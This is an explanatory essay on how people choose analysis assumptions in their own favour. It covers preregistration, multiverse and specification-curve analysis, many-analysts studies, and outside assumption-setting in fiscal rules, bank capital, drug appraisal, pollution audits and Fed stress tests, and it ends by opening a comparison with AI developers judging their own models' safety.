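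Two critics, Bak-Coleman and Devezer, challenged the article, and the journal investigated for more than seven months. In its notice, the journal cited a "lack of preregistration for measures and analyses supporting the titular claim", although the authors had stated in the article that they preregistered them. The journal also said that the authors had selected outcome measures and analyses with knowledge of the data. Jessica (2024), one of the journal's reviewers in the investigation, quotes the notice and describes the files in *Well, today we find our heroes flying along smoothly…*, a post on Gelman's blog. The authors had also claimed to have preregistered the pilot studies, but Jessica could find only a handful of preregistrations. Jessica had criticised the article in public before joining the investigation, so this account is not neutral, though it agrees with the notice.

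Two peer reviewers had complained before publication that the article included too little about the pilot studies. Gelman commented under the post that a great many published papers share the faults Jessica listed and will never face retraction. The case is weak evidence on whether preregistration reduces false positives. But it shows that a claim to have preregistered can get past 17 authors and a leading journal when nobody checks it against the files, which the critics could do because the files were public.

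### Leaving room for discovery

Following a plan too strictly can also do harm. The researchers in the sleep experiment had planned to measure net savings (deposits minus withdrawals). But participants withdrew large sums just before the study ended, which lowered net savings for reasons unrelated to sleep, so the researchers reported deposits as a better measure. If they had been forbidden to do this, readers would have seen only a number the researchers knew was misleading.

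Economists raised such drawbacks early. Brodeur and colleagues, like Sarfati and Vilfort, draw on Benjamin Olken's 2015 review of pre-analysis plans and on *In Praise of Moderation* (2020), by Abhijit Banerjee and colleagues. An economic experiment usually has several hypotheses and many outcomes, so planning for every contingency takes a lot of work, which is hardest on junior researchers without assistants. New experiments are also expensive to run, so if researchers ignore an unexpected pattern because the plan didn't mention it, they may waste data that nobody will collect again.

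These are strong arguments against banning unplanned analysis, but few supporters of preregistration want to ban it. In a 2023 survey of experimental economists that Sarfati and Vilfort cite, 83% accepted disclosed deviations from a plan, and 74% wanted clearer guidance on writing and reviewing plans. Banerjee and colleagues suggest publishing both a short report that fills in the plan as far as possible and an ordinary article that may go beyond it.

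Good disclosure lets a reader see what difference a change made. One of the psychology teams had planned to exclude anyone who failed a check question, but also dropped four people who clearly hadn't followed the instructions. The team reported that these four exclusions were unplanned and that including them changed none of the results. If the camera company had promised to use the 2021 baseline and then preferred 2023 because of the roadworks, good disclosure would mean reporting both the 25% rise and the 19% fall.

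The label "exploratory" signals that a result deserves less trust, but not how much less. Sarfati and Vilfort offer a way to calculate this. A researcher who adds an unplanned estimate describes its "deviation set", meaning all the results that would have led them to report it. The researcher then calculates the p-value or confidence interval using only those results, since readers would not have seen the estimate otherwise.

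When a researcher reports an unplanned estimate only because it is significant at the 5% level, its p-value can be corrected for that selection. If there is no effect, the researcher would report an estimate from 5% of datasets. The corrected p-value is the share of those datasets with a result at least as extreme as the one observed, which is the ordinary p-value divided by 0.05.

| Estimate divided by its standard error | Ordinary p-value | Corrected p-value |
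|---|---|---|
| 2.1 | 0.036 | 0.71 |
| 3.0 | 0.0027 | 0.054 |
| 4.0 | 0.00006 | 0.0013 |

A result that barely crosses the threshold turns out to be almost no evidence, while a very strong one survives.

Some deviations need no correction because the results didn't influence them, as when a better statistical method appears after the researchers file the plan, or they notice a plain oversight in it. A deviation prompted by results also needs no correction if those results are independent of the new estimate. Suppose the town's analyst had planned to test only weekend injuries, found no effect, and then tested weekdays. If the cameras have no effect and the two counts are independent, the weekday test still has a 5% false positive rate among the towns where the analyst runs it. The reader sees both results and so knows there were two tests.

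In the sleep experiment, Sarfati and Vilfort constructed three plausible deviation sets from the wording of the published article. Depending on the set, the correction ranged from nothing to a difference large enough to matter economically. The result therefore depends heavily on the researcher's stated reason for deviating, and the method is designed for researchers who want to find the truth. A company that added an analysis because it liked the answer could say it had corrected an oversight and avoid any correction.

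Sarfati and Vilfort therefore suggest that journals agree on a default, such as treating an unplanned finding as though the researcher had reported it only because it was significant at the 5% level. An unplanned result would then need an ordinary p-value below 0.0025 to count as significant, whatever reason the researcher gave.

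## What does running every reasonable analysis reveal?

A preregistered analysis still uses only one specification. Even if the camera company had committed to the 2023 baseline in advance, the council wouldn't know that the 2021 baseline gives the opposite answer. In a multiverse analysis, analysts run every specification they judge reasonable and report all the results. The table of three baselines for the speed cameras was a very small multiverse analysis.

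### From five choices to 210 datasets

Steegen et al. (2016) introduced the method in *Increasing Transparency Through a Multiverse Analysis*. They tried it on the study of fertility and voting that Gelman and Loken had discussed along with the one on red and pink shirts. In that study, Durante, Rae and Griskevicius surveyed 275 women and then another 502. They reported that when women were most fertile, single women were less religious, women in relationships were more religious, and political views shifted in a similar way.

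Steegen et al. began by listing the choices that the survey data did not settle, with the defensible options for each:

- Which days of the cycle count as high and low fertility (five options).
- How to estimate the start of a woman's next period, which fixes her day in the cycle (two options in the first survey, three in the second).
- Whether to treat a woman who ticked "dating or involved with only one partner" as single, treat her as in a relationship, or leave her out (three options).
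- Whether to exclude women with irregular cycles, going by the dates they gave or by the cycle length they reported (three options, including no exclusion).
- Whether to exclude women who were unsure of their dates (two options).

Multiplying the options gives 180 combinations for the first survey and 270 for the second. Some make no sense, because an analyst who excludes women based on the cycle length they reported should not then use a different length, calculated from their dates, to place the remaining women in their cycles. Dropping these combinations leaves 120 for the first survey and 210 for the second. Steegen et al. then ran the original test on every resulting dataset.

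| Outcome | Published p-value | Specifications with p below 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Religiosity, first survey | 0.012 | 7 of 120 (6%) |
| Religiosity, second survey | 0.004 | 88 of 210 (42%) |
| Economic attitudes | Not significant | 8% |
| Social attitudes | 0.001 | 49% |
| Preferred candidate | 0.004 | 46% |
| Candidate to donate to | 0.002 | 57% |

The first religiosity result nearly vanishes. Preregistration would not have exposed this, because readers would still have seen only one of the 120 specifications.

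The middling percentages are harder to interpret, so Steegen et al. also show which choices produce which results. For social attitudes, the result depends mostly on how the analysis classifies women who ticked "dating or involved with only one partner". The effect is almost always significant if they count as single and almost never if they count as being in a relationship. The data can't show which classification is right, but a clearer survey question would have settled it and cut the specifications to 40 and 70. Researchers can therefore use a multiverse to find out what to measure better next time, even when it leaves the present question open.

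### A test for the whole set

The specifications share most of their data, as the 32 versions of the shirt study do, so if one is wrong, the others tend to be wrong too. "42% of specifications" is therefore not a measure of how likely the effect is to be real.

In *Specification Curve* (2015), Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson proposed a way to test all the specifications jointly. They later published the method as *Specification curve analysis* (2020). The curve is a graph that plots the estimates from smallest to largest and marks under each one the choices that produced it.

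Simonsohn and colleagues' main example is a 2014 study reporting that hurricanes with feminine names kill more people, supposedly because people take them less seriously. The researchers decided to leave out the two deadliest storms, Katrina and Audrey, after running the analysis with them included. Critics published four letters, each arguing for a different analysis in which the effect disappeared. Simonsohn's team varied which storms to drop, how to measure femininity, which statistical model to fit, what to adjust for and how the effect should depend on a storm's severity, which gave 1,728 specifications. Estimates ranged from one fewer death for a feminine name to 12 more, and 1,704 of them had the predicted sign, but only 37 were statistically significant.

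To find out what chance alone would produce, they did the following:

1. Shuffle the names among the hurricanes, leaving deaths, damage and everything else in place. Any link between name and deaths is now accidental.
2. Run all 1,728 specifications on the shuffled data and count the significant results.
3. Repeat this 500 times.
4. Compare the real count with the 500 shuffled ones.

In 425 of the 500 shuffles, at least 37 specifications were significant, so the joint p-value is 0.85. The seemingly overwhelming agreement on sign is also unremarkable (p = 0.156), because shuffled data often produce nearly unanimous results in one direction or the other.

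The test assumes that any storm could have received any name, which is doubtful before 1979, when nearly all Atlantic hurricanes had names of the same gender. It is better suited to an experiment, such as a well-known study of hiring in which economists sent employers fictitious résumés with randomly assigned names. Résumés with distinctively Black names drew fewer calls. Simonsohn and colleagues ran 90 specifications on the study's data and found that 85 were significant. Shuffled data almost never produced that many significant results (p < .002).

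The same study also reported that a better résumé helped Black applicants less than white applicants, but the method gives mixed evidence for this. The median estimate has a joint p-value of 0.030, while the number of significant specifications has one of 0.162. If an analyst chooses between these summaries after seeing both, the results can influence the choice, so the summary also needs to be chosen in advance. Simonsohn and colleagues suggest that researchers preregister the whole curve.

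### Whoever lists the options shapes the spread

Suppose the council asks for a multiverse analysis instead of a single baseline. The company and an opponent of the cameras each submit three specifications, all using the same police counts.

| Company's baselines | 2024 change | Opponent's baselines | 2024 change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023, the most recent year (124) | down 19% | 2021, before the roadworks (80) | up 25% |
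| Average of 2022 and 2023, since one year is noisy (110) | down 9% | Average of 2021 and 2022, since 2023 was exceptional (88) | up 14% |
| The rising trend of 2021 to 2023, continued to 2024 (144) | down 31% | Middle value of the three years, which one odd year can't distort (96) | up 4% |

There is a respectable reason for every entry, and the results in each list clearly favor one conclusion. The company is now choosing a list of results instead of a single result. This is the main objection to the method, and its inventors largely accept it. Steegen et al. call a multiverse analysis "inherently subjective", and Simonsohn and colleagues say that only an expert, not an algorithm, can decide which specifications to include.

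Their defence is that selection is harder to hide in a list than in a single number. That is partly right. A council that sees three baselines may well ask why 2021 isn't among them, but only if it knows enough to ask. The hurricane reanalysis also left out tropical storms, which have gendered names and kill people, and would have more than doubled the sample. The supplement to *Specification curve analysis* mentions this and explains that most researchers can't expand their data so easily, so readers at least know about the decision and can disagree with it.

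One safeguard is to take the options from a source the analyst doesn't control. Steegen et al. took theirs, where possible, from other papers by Durante and her collaborators, who had divided the cycle in four other ways. This made it hard for the original team to call those options unreasonable. The company's opponent could similarly ask which baselines the company had used in reports to other towns.

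In the dispute over ideology and immigration research, two lists of analyses of the same experiment gave very different results. Only three of the critics' 84 models, described in the first section, showed an effect. Borjas and Breznau had already run a specification curve with 883 models and found an effect in 88% of them, using a looser threshold of p < 0.10. Those 883 models were the combinations of choices that already appeared in the paper's tables, so a reader learns little from their number.

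The two sides disagree about whether to adjust for the teams' academic disciplines, and neither 883 models nor 84 can settle that question. Without any adjustments, the estimates of pro- and anti-immigration teams barely differ on average. The gap becomes large and significant only after adjusting for discipline. Borjas and Breznau defend the adjustment by arguing that a discipline may shape both a researcher's politics and their methods. *No evidence of ideological bias in immigration research* counters that nobody has explained why disciplines should hide a link between politics and estimates, and that such patterns often signal a badly specified model. Borjas and Breznau (2026) stood by the finding in *A Lack of Robustness in Robustness Checking from Auspurg and Brüderl* and pointed out that they had acknowledged its small sample from the start.

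### Poor options can bury a real effect

An analyst can also mislead by including too many analyses. Suppose the town's speed cameras really cut injuries by 20% on the roads where they stand, entirely by slowing drivers down, and those roads account for a quarter of the town's injuries. An analyst might count injuries on the camera roads or across the whole town, and might or might not adjust for traffic speed.

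Counting only the camera roads, without adjusting for speed, gives the true fall of 20%. Counting the whole town dilutes it to 5%. Adjusting for speed gives zero in both cases, because it compares periods in which drivers went equally fast and so removes the only way the cameras work. The median of the four results is a fall of 2.5%, and half show no effect. Someone who wanted the contract cancelled could present the four analyses as a thorough check.

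Del Giudice and Gangestad (2021), in *A Traveler's Guide to the Multiverse*, therefore sort decisions into three types before running anything. In a Type E decision, the options are equivalent, meaning they measure the same thing about equally well, and they belong in one multiverse. The town analyst's choice between calendar months and four-week periods is an example. In a Type N decision, the options are not equivalent, and the analyst should leave out those known to be worse, like the adjustment for speed. In a Type U decision, the options may well give different answers, and it is uncertain which is right.

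The town's baselines are Type U because nobody knows how much the roadworks inflated the counts. Del Giudice and Gangestad advise exploring such alternatives separately. Averaging the original three gives a 2% rise, but that isn't the answer to anyone's question.

A simulation shows how including weak analysis options can hide a real effect. In the simulated data on 300 people, inflammation raises depression with a standardised effect of 0.20. Four laboratory markers measure inflammation, one of them badly. Combining 19 ways of using the markers, 16 sets of adjustments and four rules for extreme values gives 1,216 specifications. Their median effect is 0.01, and only 27% are significant, some with the wrong sign. Removing the weaker options leaves six specifications, all significant, with effects between 0.14 and 0.16. These estimates are slightly low because even the better markers are imperfect.

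But the six are correct only if the analyst is right about how fatigue relates to inflammation and depression. In the simulation, both cause fatigue, and adjusting for a shared consequence distorts the link between its causes. A researcher who instead believed that inflammation causes fatigue, which then causes depression, would have to adjust for fatigue to isolate the direct effect of inflammation. The corresponding six specifications give effects between −0.04 and 0.01. Del Giudice and Gangestad keep the two sets apart and say that choosing between them would take further evidence or better theory.

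Published studies have the same weakness. Del Giudice and Gangestad criticise a study of teenagers' technology use and well-being for including more than 15,000 shortened versions of its questionnaires. One full questionnaire has 25 items and a reliability of about 0.80, so roughly 80% of the variation in its scores is signal. They estimate that a single item has a reliability of 0.14, so noise would shrink almost any association measured with it.

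So a multiverse analysis is not automatically neutral. Authors usually want to find an effect, but critics and companies accused of causing harm may want to find none, and including weak options helps them do so. Bryan et al. (2019) warn in *Replicator degrees of freedom allow publication of misleading failures to replicate* that researchers who repeat other people's studies can also exploit the choices they make.

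Sorting the options lets an analyst with a stake in the outcome dismiss any specification with an awkward result as "not equivalent". Del Giudice and Gangestad reply that analysts must justify each classification with evidence or theory. That requirement helps most when the analyst has recorded the classification before seeing the results. Classifications will often be hard to justify, however. Short et al. (2026), in *Multicurious*, a guide to the method, observe that researchers' choices are often defensible but seldom rest on strong theory, which suggests that many decisions are Type U.

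### Asking independent analysts

A list of options also covers only the choices that somebody noticed. Huntington-Klein et al. (2021) point out that articles have room to describe only some of a researcher's decisions, and that peer reviewers may be unable to judge the rest even with the full code. Many-analysts studies avoid the need for a list by giving several teams the same data and question and letting each team analyze the data as it thinks best.

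In *Many Analysts, One Data Set* (2018), Silberzahn and colleagues asked 29 teams whether football referees give more red cards to players with darker skin. Twenty teams found a significant effect and nine didn't. The estimates ranged from slightly lower odds of a red card for darker-skinned players to nearly three times the odds. In *Variability in the analysis of a single neuroimaging dataset by many teams* (2020), Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues gave 70 teams the same brain scans and nine hypotheses to test. No two teams processed the scans the same way.

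The immigration experiment, which Breznau, Rinke and Wuttke published in 2022, had a similar outcome. No two of its 71 teams produced the same set of numbers. Borjas and Breznau add that no single choice mattered much and that the variation came from combinations of choices. This is a good reason to prefer a multiverse to the usual robustness check, in which a researcher changes one assumption at a time and finds that the answer barely moves. However, the teams were not fully independent, because all of them began by reproducing an earlier study that had found no effect. Borjas and Breznau suspect that this drew the estimates towards zero.

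Organisers may also have picked questions on which analysts were likely to disagree. *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences*, published in *Nature*, deals with this by sampling 100 studies from 2009 to 2018. At least five analysts re-examined one claim from each study using the original data, producing 504 reanalyses. The conclusion matched the original in 74% of them. Another 24% found no effect or nothing conclusive, and 2% found the opposite. For 34 of the 100 claims, every analyst agreed with the original authors.

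Effect sizes were much less stable. Only 34% of the reanalyses came within 0.05 standard deviations of the original estimate, and 57% came within 0.20. Claims from experiments held up better than claims from observational data, probably because experiments leave analysts fewer choices. Analysts who rated themselves as more expert were no closer to the original results than the others.

The reanalyses also tended to find smaller effects, averaging 0.49 standard deviations compared with 0.73 in the original studies. This would be expected if the original authors had favoured specifications that supported their claims. The *Nature* article notes that the analysts may instead have favoured specifications that weakened those claims, since people invited to check a finding might enjoy overturning it. The gap is consistent with both explanations, but it is a reason to discount a published effect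 that nobody else has analysed.

These projects need a lot of labour (457 analysts in this case) and access to the raw data, which an analyst with a stake in the result may refuse to share. They also leave the reader with a range of answers. A council can use that range if every answer favours renewing the contract. If the answers disagree, as the three baselines do, the council still has to decide which assumptions to act on, or find someone without a stake to choose them.

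## What happens when someone else chooses the assumptions?

The council could let someone with no stake in the contract choose the baseline, such as a road engineer from another county. This helps only if the company has no say in who the engineer is or what they earn. Governments have tried versions of this for budgets, bank capital, drug prices and pollution.

### Chile's copper price

Chile's government depends heavily on revenue from copper, whose price swings widely. Under the country's fiscal rule, it bases its spending on the revenue it would collect if copper were at its long-run price and the economy at its trend level of output. Both figures are assumptions, and a finance minister who wants to spend more would prefer high estimates of both.

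Suppose every 10 cents on the price of a pound of copper brings the government $1 billion a year. Copper sells for $4.50, and the best guess for its average price over the next ten years is $3.50. The government should treat $10 billion of this year's revenue as temporary and save it. A minister who could declare a long-run price of $4.40 would have to save only $1 billion, and nobody could prove the figure wrong for a decade.

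Chile therefore asks two committees of outside experts for the figures. Each member of the copper committee submits a forecast, and the finance ministry drops the highest and lowest and averages the rest. In the round described in Plusmining's *2026 Budget*, experts registered by the end of June, the ministry and its budget office picked the members in July, and the members had until mid-August to submit their projections.

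The economist Jeffrey Frankel has made the main case for having someone else choose the assumptions. Frankel (2011) argues that official forecasts in Europe and the United States are too optimistic in booms, so governments spend revenue they should save, and that Chile avoids this by using expert panels. Across 33 countries, Frankel found that official budget forecasts were too favourable on average, by about 0.2% of GDP one year ahead and 1.5% three years ahead. *Fiscal Procyclicality and Over-optimism in Official Forecasts* (2017) reports a worse bias in countries bound by the European Union's Stability and Growth Pact, which limits deficits to 3% of GDP. A government about to breach the limit could forecast faster growth instead of cutting spending, so where governments chose their own assumptions, the strict rule mainly encouraged them to bias those assumptions.

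Chile is only one case, however, and the timing made its system look better. The price of copper more than tripled between 2003 and 2006, so almost any forecast made before the rise would have looked cautious. The committees also control only two assumptions. The ministry still makes the ordinary revenue forecasts, and in 2024 the government missed its target after overestimating revenue.

### Banks that measured their own risk

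Bank regulators once did the opposite and let banks choose the assumptions, despite their interest in the result, because the banks knew more. A bank's capital is the shareholders' money that absorbs losses before depositors or taxpayers have to. The amount a bank needs depends on a weight given to each loan to reflect its risk. Regulators set these weights under the standard method, but Basel II, an international agreement of 2004, let large banks derive them from their own models, mainly from their estimates of how likely each borrower was to default. A bank that estimated lower risks needed less capital.

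*The Limits of Model‐Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2022) used data on individual loans in Germany and found that banks systematically reported less risk than their loans carried. The understatement was larger at banks that gained more from it. Honest errors in a new model could explain some understatement, but there is no obvious reason those errors would be larger at the banks that stood to gain more.

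Comparing banks that lent to the same borrower gives stronger evidence. In a syndicated loan, several banks share one loan, and each reports its own estimate of the risk. Plosser and Santos, in *Banks' incentives and inconsistent risk models*, found that banks with less capital, which had the most to gain from a low estimate, reported lower risk. The pattern remained after adjusting for each bank's general tendency to report high or low, so a few habitually optimistic banks don't fully explain it. It was stronger for large, risky and opaque loans, where a regulator would find a low estimate hardest to challenge. Low-capital banks' estimates also explained loan prices less well, which suggests that they contained less information.

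Regulators responded by taking back part of the choice. Under the output floor, which the Basel Committee agreed in 2017, a bank can still use its own models, but its total risk-weighted assets cannot fall below 72.5% of the standard method's figure. If a bank has $100 billion of risk-weighted assets by the standard method and $50 billion by its own models, the floor raises the lower figure to $72.5 billion. With a capital requirement of 8%, the bank must then hold $5.8 billion of capital instead of $4 billion.

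| Who sets the weights | Risk-weighted assets | Capital required |
|---|---|---|
| Regulators | $100 billion | $8 billion |
| The bank | $50 billion | $4 billion |
| The bank, subject to the floor | $72.5 billion | $5.8 billion |

The floor caps what a bank can gain from a model that understates risk, without anybody having to prove the model wrong. It also penalises a bank whose low risk estimates are correct. Such a bank could replace some of its safe loans with riskier ones that carry the same standard weight, earn more interest and need no more capital. The European Union began phasing in the floor only in 2025, so there is little evidence yet on how banks respond.

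The US stress test gives banks less say over the assumptions. Each year the Federal Reserve imagines a severe recession and uses its own models to project how much each large bank would lose. The president appoints the governors who approve the test, the Senate confirms them, and the Fed pays its staff from its own income, so neither the governors nor the staff depend on a bank for their jobs. Since 2020 the results have helped to set each bank's capital requirement, which includes a buffer on top of a minimum. According to the Federal Reserve's *Enhanced Transparency and Public Accountability of the Supervisory Stress Test Models* (2025), the buffer equals the projected fall in the bank's capital ratio plus a year of planned dividends. A bank whose ratio starts at 12% and falls to 8.5% in the imagined recession, and which plans dividends worth 0.5%, needs a buffer of 4%.

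Capital ratios at the tested banks have more than doubled since 2009. The Federal Reserve credits both stress testing and stronger capital requirements. Since both were introduced after the same crisis, it is unclear from the increase how much stress testing contributed.

### England's rules for drug companies

In England, a drug company builds the model used to estimate whether its drug is worth the money, but the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) fixes some of the assumptions. NICE advises whether the National Health Service should pay for a new drug, based largely on an estimate of what the drug costs for each quality-adjusted life year (QALY) it adds. One QALY is a year in full health. The company submits the estimate, and its main analysis must follow NICE's "reference case", which specifies whose costs count, how to measure quality of life, and how much to discount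 future costs and benefits.

Suppose a treatment costs £10,000 today and gives a patient one extra healthy year in 30 years. At NICE's usual discount rate of 3.5% a year, that future year is worth 0.36 of a QALY today, so the treatment costs about £28,000 per QALY. At 1.5%, the same treatment costs less than £16,000 per QALY. Economists have defended both rates, and a company free to choose would find the arguments for 1.5% more persuasive. NICE allows the lower rate in narrow circumstances, so a company can still argue that its drug qualifies.

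A reference case can't settle every assumption. Many cancer trials end while most of the patients are still alive, so the company has to assume how much longer they will live. Several survival curves may fit the trial data equally well but give very different answers over twenty years. In England, an outside research team, usually at a university, checks the company's model and reruns it with the assumptions the team prefers. A public research funder commissions and pays the team. The company pays NICE a fee for the appraisal but doesn't choose the reviewers. A committee recruited by NICE, with members from medicine, universities, industry and the public, then decides which assumptions to accept.

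In a 2005 *BMJ* study, Alec Miners and colleagues compared the estimates that companies and university teams had submitted for the same treatments in NICE's early years. On average, the companies estimated a lower cost per QALY for their own treatments than the university teams did. We would expect this gap if companies favoured convenient assumptions, but it doesn't measure their error, because nobody observed the true cost per QALY and the university teams might have leaned towards caution.

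### Who pays the auditor

An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat comes much closer to measuring the error, because the researchers could check auditors' reports against actual pollution. Since 1996, factories there with high pollution potential have had to submit a yearly audit of their emissions. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor. The regulator already had some safeguards in place. It recertified auditors every two years, could strike off any who filed false reports, and barred audit firms from auditing the same factory for more than three years in a row.

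These safeguards achieved little. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, report that factories paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, which was usually less than it would have cost to take and analyse the samples properly. Presumably, some auditors skipped some of the measurements.

The researchers took 473 factories around Ahmedabad and Surat and randomly assigned about half to a new system for two years:

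- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to accept.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work.
- Staff from independent engineering colleges revisited the factory unannounced and repeated a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, pay also depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

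Late in the second year, the colleges also repeated readings in factories under the old system, without warning the auditors. The reported figures were on average 0.30 standard deviations below the repeat readings. A standard deviation here measures how widely readings varied between factories. Many of the false readings were just under the legal limit, where they were less likely to attract attention than an implausibly clean result.

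| | Factory hires the auditor | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Readings falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | About 6% |
| Reported pollution relative to repeat readings | 0.30 standard deviations too low | Half to 70% of the gap closed |
| Pollution six months after the last audit | Comparison group | 0.21 standard deviations lower |

The same auditors behaved differently under the two systems. In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both, and the improvement remained when Duflo and colleagues compared each firm's work under one system with its work under the other. So the new system didn't work merely by attracting more honest people. Factories then cut their emissions. The dirtiest factories made the largest cuts, since they had the most to fear once the regulator received accurate reports.

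The experiment tested the four changes together, so it can't show which mattered most. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depend on each other. Without repeat readings, an auditor could collect the higher fee and still take a bribe. If factories could still choose their auditors, those known for leniency would still win business, whatever the checks found. Some non-experimental evidence suggests that paying for accuracy helped on its own in the second year.

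Gujarat's auditors reported false data, whereas the camera company chose a true but convenient comparison. If dependence on a client can lead auditors to invent readings even though they could lose their licence, it can probably also influence choices that carry no such risk. The remedy is harder to apply to these choices, because an engineering college can measure the sulphur dioxide from a chimney again, but nobody can measure which baseline or discount rate is right.

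### Pressure on the chooser

An interested party that can't choose the assumption may try to influence whoever does. Chile's committees are vulnerable because the finance ministry, which wants to spend, also picks their members. Dropping the highest and lowest forecasts protects the average against one compliant expert but does little if the ministry picks many of them. Random assignment, as in Gujarat, would give the ministry less control over who serves.

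Payment can have the same effect without anyone rigging an appointment. Duflo and colleagues cite a comparison of two credit rating agencies that rated the same companies. Investors paid one agency, and the companies paid the other. The two agencies' ratings differed more where the company-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake.

Governments can also overrule a body that sets assumptions independently of companies. For years NICE generally regarded drugs as good value if they cost less than £20,000 to £30,000 per QALY. In December 2025 the British government agreed to raise that range to £25,000 to £35,000 as part of a trade deal in which the United States spared British medicines from tariffs. But the change was public and applied to all drugs, so no single company could use it to rescue one weak submission.

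Whoever chooses the assumptions may also have their own stake in the result. In *Preserving the Dynamism and Credibility of Stress Testing* (2025), Michael Barr, a Federal Reserve governor who was at the Treasury in 2009, recalls that officials first ran the stress tests to reverse a loss of confidence in the banks. A regulator in that position has reasons to hope for a reassuring result, even though it doesn't want lower capital requirements for their own sake.

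### One assumption for everyone

A neutral chooser can be wrong, and then everyone who has to use the assumption is wrong at once. Suppose ten banks each use their own model, and each model has a one in ten chance of badly underestimating mortgage losses. If the errors are independent, an average of one bank will be short of capital in a housing crash, and the chance that all ten will be short is one in ten billion. If all ten use the same model, with the same chance of error, the average is still one bank, but the chance that all ten will be short rises to one in ten.

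The banks' separate models were never very independent, since the German evidence suggests that banks skewed theirs in the same direction. Replacing them with a regulator's model removes that bias but adds the risk that one mistake will affect every bank. Chile's averaging of several experts' estimates partly protects against this, as many-analysts studies do, but it can't remove an error that all the experts share.

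Outsiders also know less. A bank knows more about its borrowers than any regulator ever will, which is why Basel II let banks make the estimates. Outsiders who need that information may have to ask the interested party for it. Barr objects that the Fed's revised model of bank revenue relies on the industry's own estimates of some income and expenses, which gives banks a reason to make those estimates more optimistic. England's division of labour handles this problem better than most. NICE fixes the assumptions common to all drugs, such as the discount rate, while the company proposes those that require knowledge of the drug and a reviewer challenges them.

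### Should the Federal Reserve publish its models?

Even when someone else chooses the assumption, an interested party that knows it in advance may be able to manipulate the result by changing its behaviour. If the council announced that it would judge the cameras by injuries on weekdays, the company could focus on slowing weekday traffic. Regulators therefore have a reason to keep their methods secret, but secrecy prevents outsiders from finding mistakes in them. The Federal Reserve has argued about this trade-off for two years.

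The Fed used to publish its recession scenario each February and some information about its models, but not their full details. In December 2024 it announced that it would open both to public comment. Banking and business groups sued the same month. According to Mondaq's *Federal Reserve requests comment on proposal to enhance the transparency and accountability*, they claimed that the framework's opacity broke the Administrative Procedure Act, which governs how federal agencies make rules. In October 2025 the Fed's board voted 6–1 to propose publishing the models and inviting comment every year on the scenarios and any important changes to the models.

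Michelle Bowman, the Fed's vice chair for supervision, supported the proposal. The ABA Banking Journal (2025), published by the American Bankers Association, reports that she complained that the tests had always had limited transparency, "unreasonable year-over-year volatility" and no meaningful appeals process. The Federal Reserve adds that banks can plan better and lend more if they can work out how much capital a new line of business will require. Researcher degrees of freedom are another reason to support the proposal, because a regulator that picks its models in private could adjust them after seeing which banks would fail, without any outsider knowing.

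Barr cast the vote against. In *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability* (2025), he expects banks to shift into assets whose risk the published models underestimate, and to buy temporary protection that works in the test but that they couldn't realistically maintain in a crisis. If many banks crowd into the same assets, the test creates a new danger. Banks may also neglect their own risk models and manage their risk by the Fed's, which Barr calls a "model monoculture".

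Barr also expects the comment process to push capital requirements only downwards. Banks will object where a model sets requirements too high and keep quiet where it sets them too low, so even a regulator that weighs every comment fairly will become more lenient over time. The selection is the same as in p-hacking, except that here the banks choose which errors to report. Comments from people who want stricter tests could offset this, but few outsiders have as much money or expertise as a bank to devote to the details.

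Along with disclosure, the Fed proposed changes to its models for credit, market and operational risk. According to Barr's statement, using the changed models in 2024 or 2025 would have raised projected capital ratios by about one percentage point, equivalent to some $115 billion. That estimate, the largest number in his statement, reflects less cautious models and includes nothing for gaming. The Fed expected changes to its revenue model to largely offset the increase, but Barr doubted the offset would last. He also notes that the Fed admitted in its proposal that gaming would increase but did not try to estimate by how much, so the disputed harm from disclosure remains unmeasured.

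Public comment has already delayed updates to banks' capital buffers. In February 2026 the board kept the existing buffers in place. *FRB Finalizes 2026 Bank Stress Tests* reported that they would stay until 2027, when the Fed could use models that had been through public comment. In *Statements on Stress Test Capital Buffer Extension and Final 2026 Stress Test* (2026), Barr dissented again because the buffers would no longer reflect the banks' latest risks.

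In the June results, the banks' combined capital fell by less than in any test since the 2020 reform, as Campbell (2026) reported in *Banks ace stress test, but no capital changes at stake*. The smaller decline could mean the banks were stronger, but an easier test would produce the same result, and Barr had already described the scenario proposed for 2026 as being at the low end of severity.

The board adopted the reforms on 30 September 2026, again by 6–1, according to Campbell's *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios* (2026). It will also average each bank's results over two years. Bao's (鲍) *美联储6比1投票通过压力测试改革*, published by the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn, reports the Fed's estimate that the changes will halve the yearly swings in capital requirements without materially altering their overall level. Averaging starts in 2028 so that it uses only models the public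 has had a chance to comment on. The banking associations welcomed the result. Christopher Appel, a former Fed official now at the campaign group Better Markets, argued that the stress tests are increasingly hollow, and that the Fed should stop using them to set capital requirements and keep them as a flexible way of finding weaknesses.

Publishing the assumptions helps outsiders who distrust the regulator, while keeping them secret helps a regulator that distrusts the banks. Gujarat's researchers met both needs by letting every auditor know that the colleges would repeat 20% of readings, but not which ones. The Fed could do something similar by lodging its scenarios under seal before the date on which it measures banks' balance sheets, and publishing them afterwards. Outsiders could then verify that it hadn't tailored the recession to the banks, and the banks couldn't have prepared for it.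 Sealing works less well for the models because the Fed reuses them, so a bank that reads this year's model after the test also learns most of next year's.

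## Which assumptions can an AI developer choose in its own favour?

An AI developer that judges the safety of its own model is in much the same position as a bank under Basel II. The developer knows more about the model than anyone else, gains from a reassuring answer, and chooses most of the assumptions. It presents its judgement in a safety argument, a structured case that the model's risk is acceptable. It then checks the result against its safety framework, a published policy linking levels of AI capability to required precautions. A capability threshold is the level at which new precautions are required, which may cost money or delay a release.

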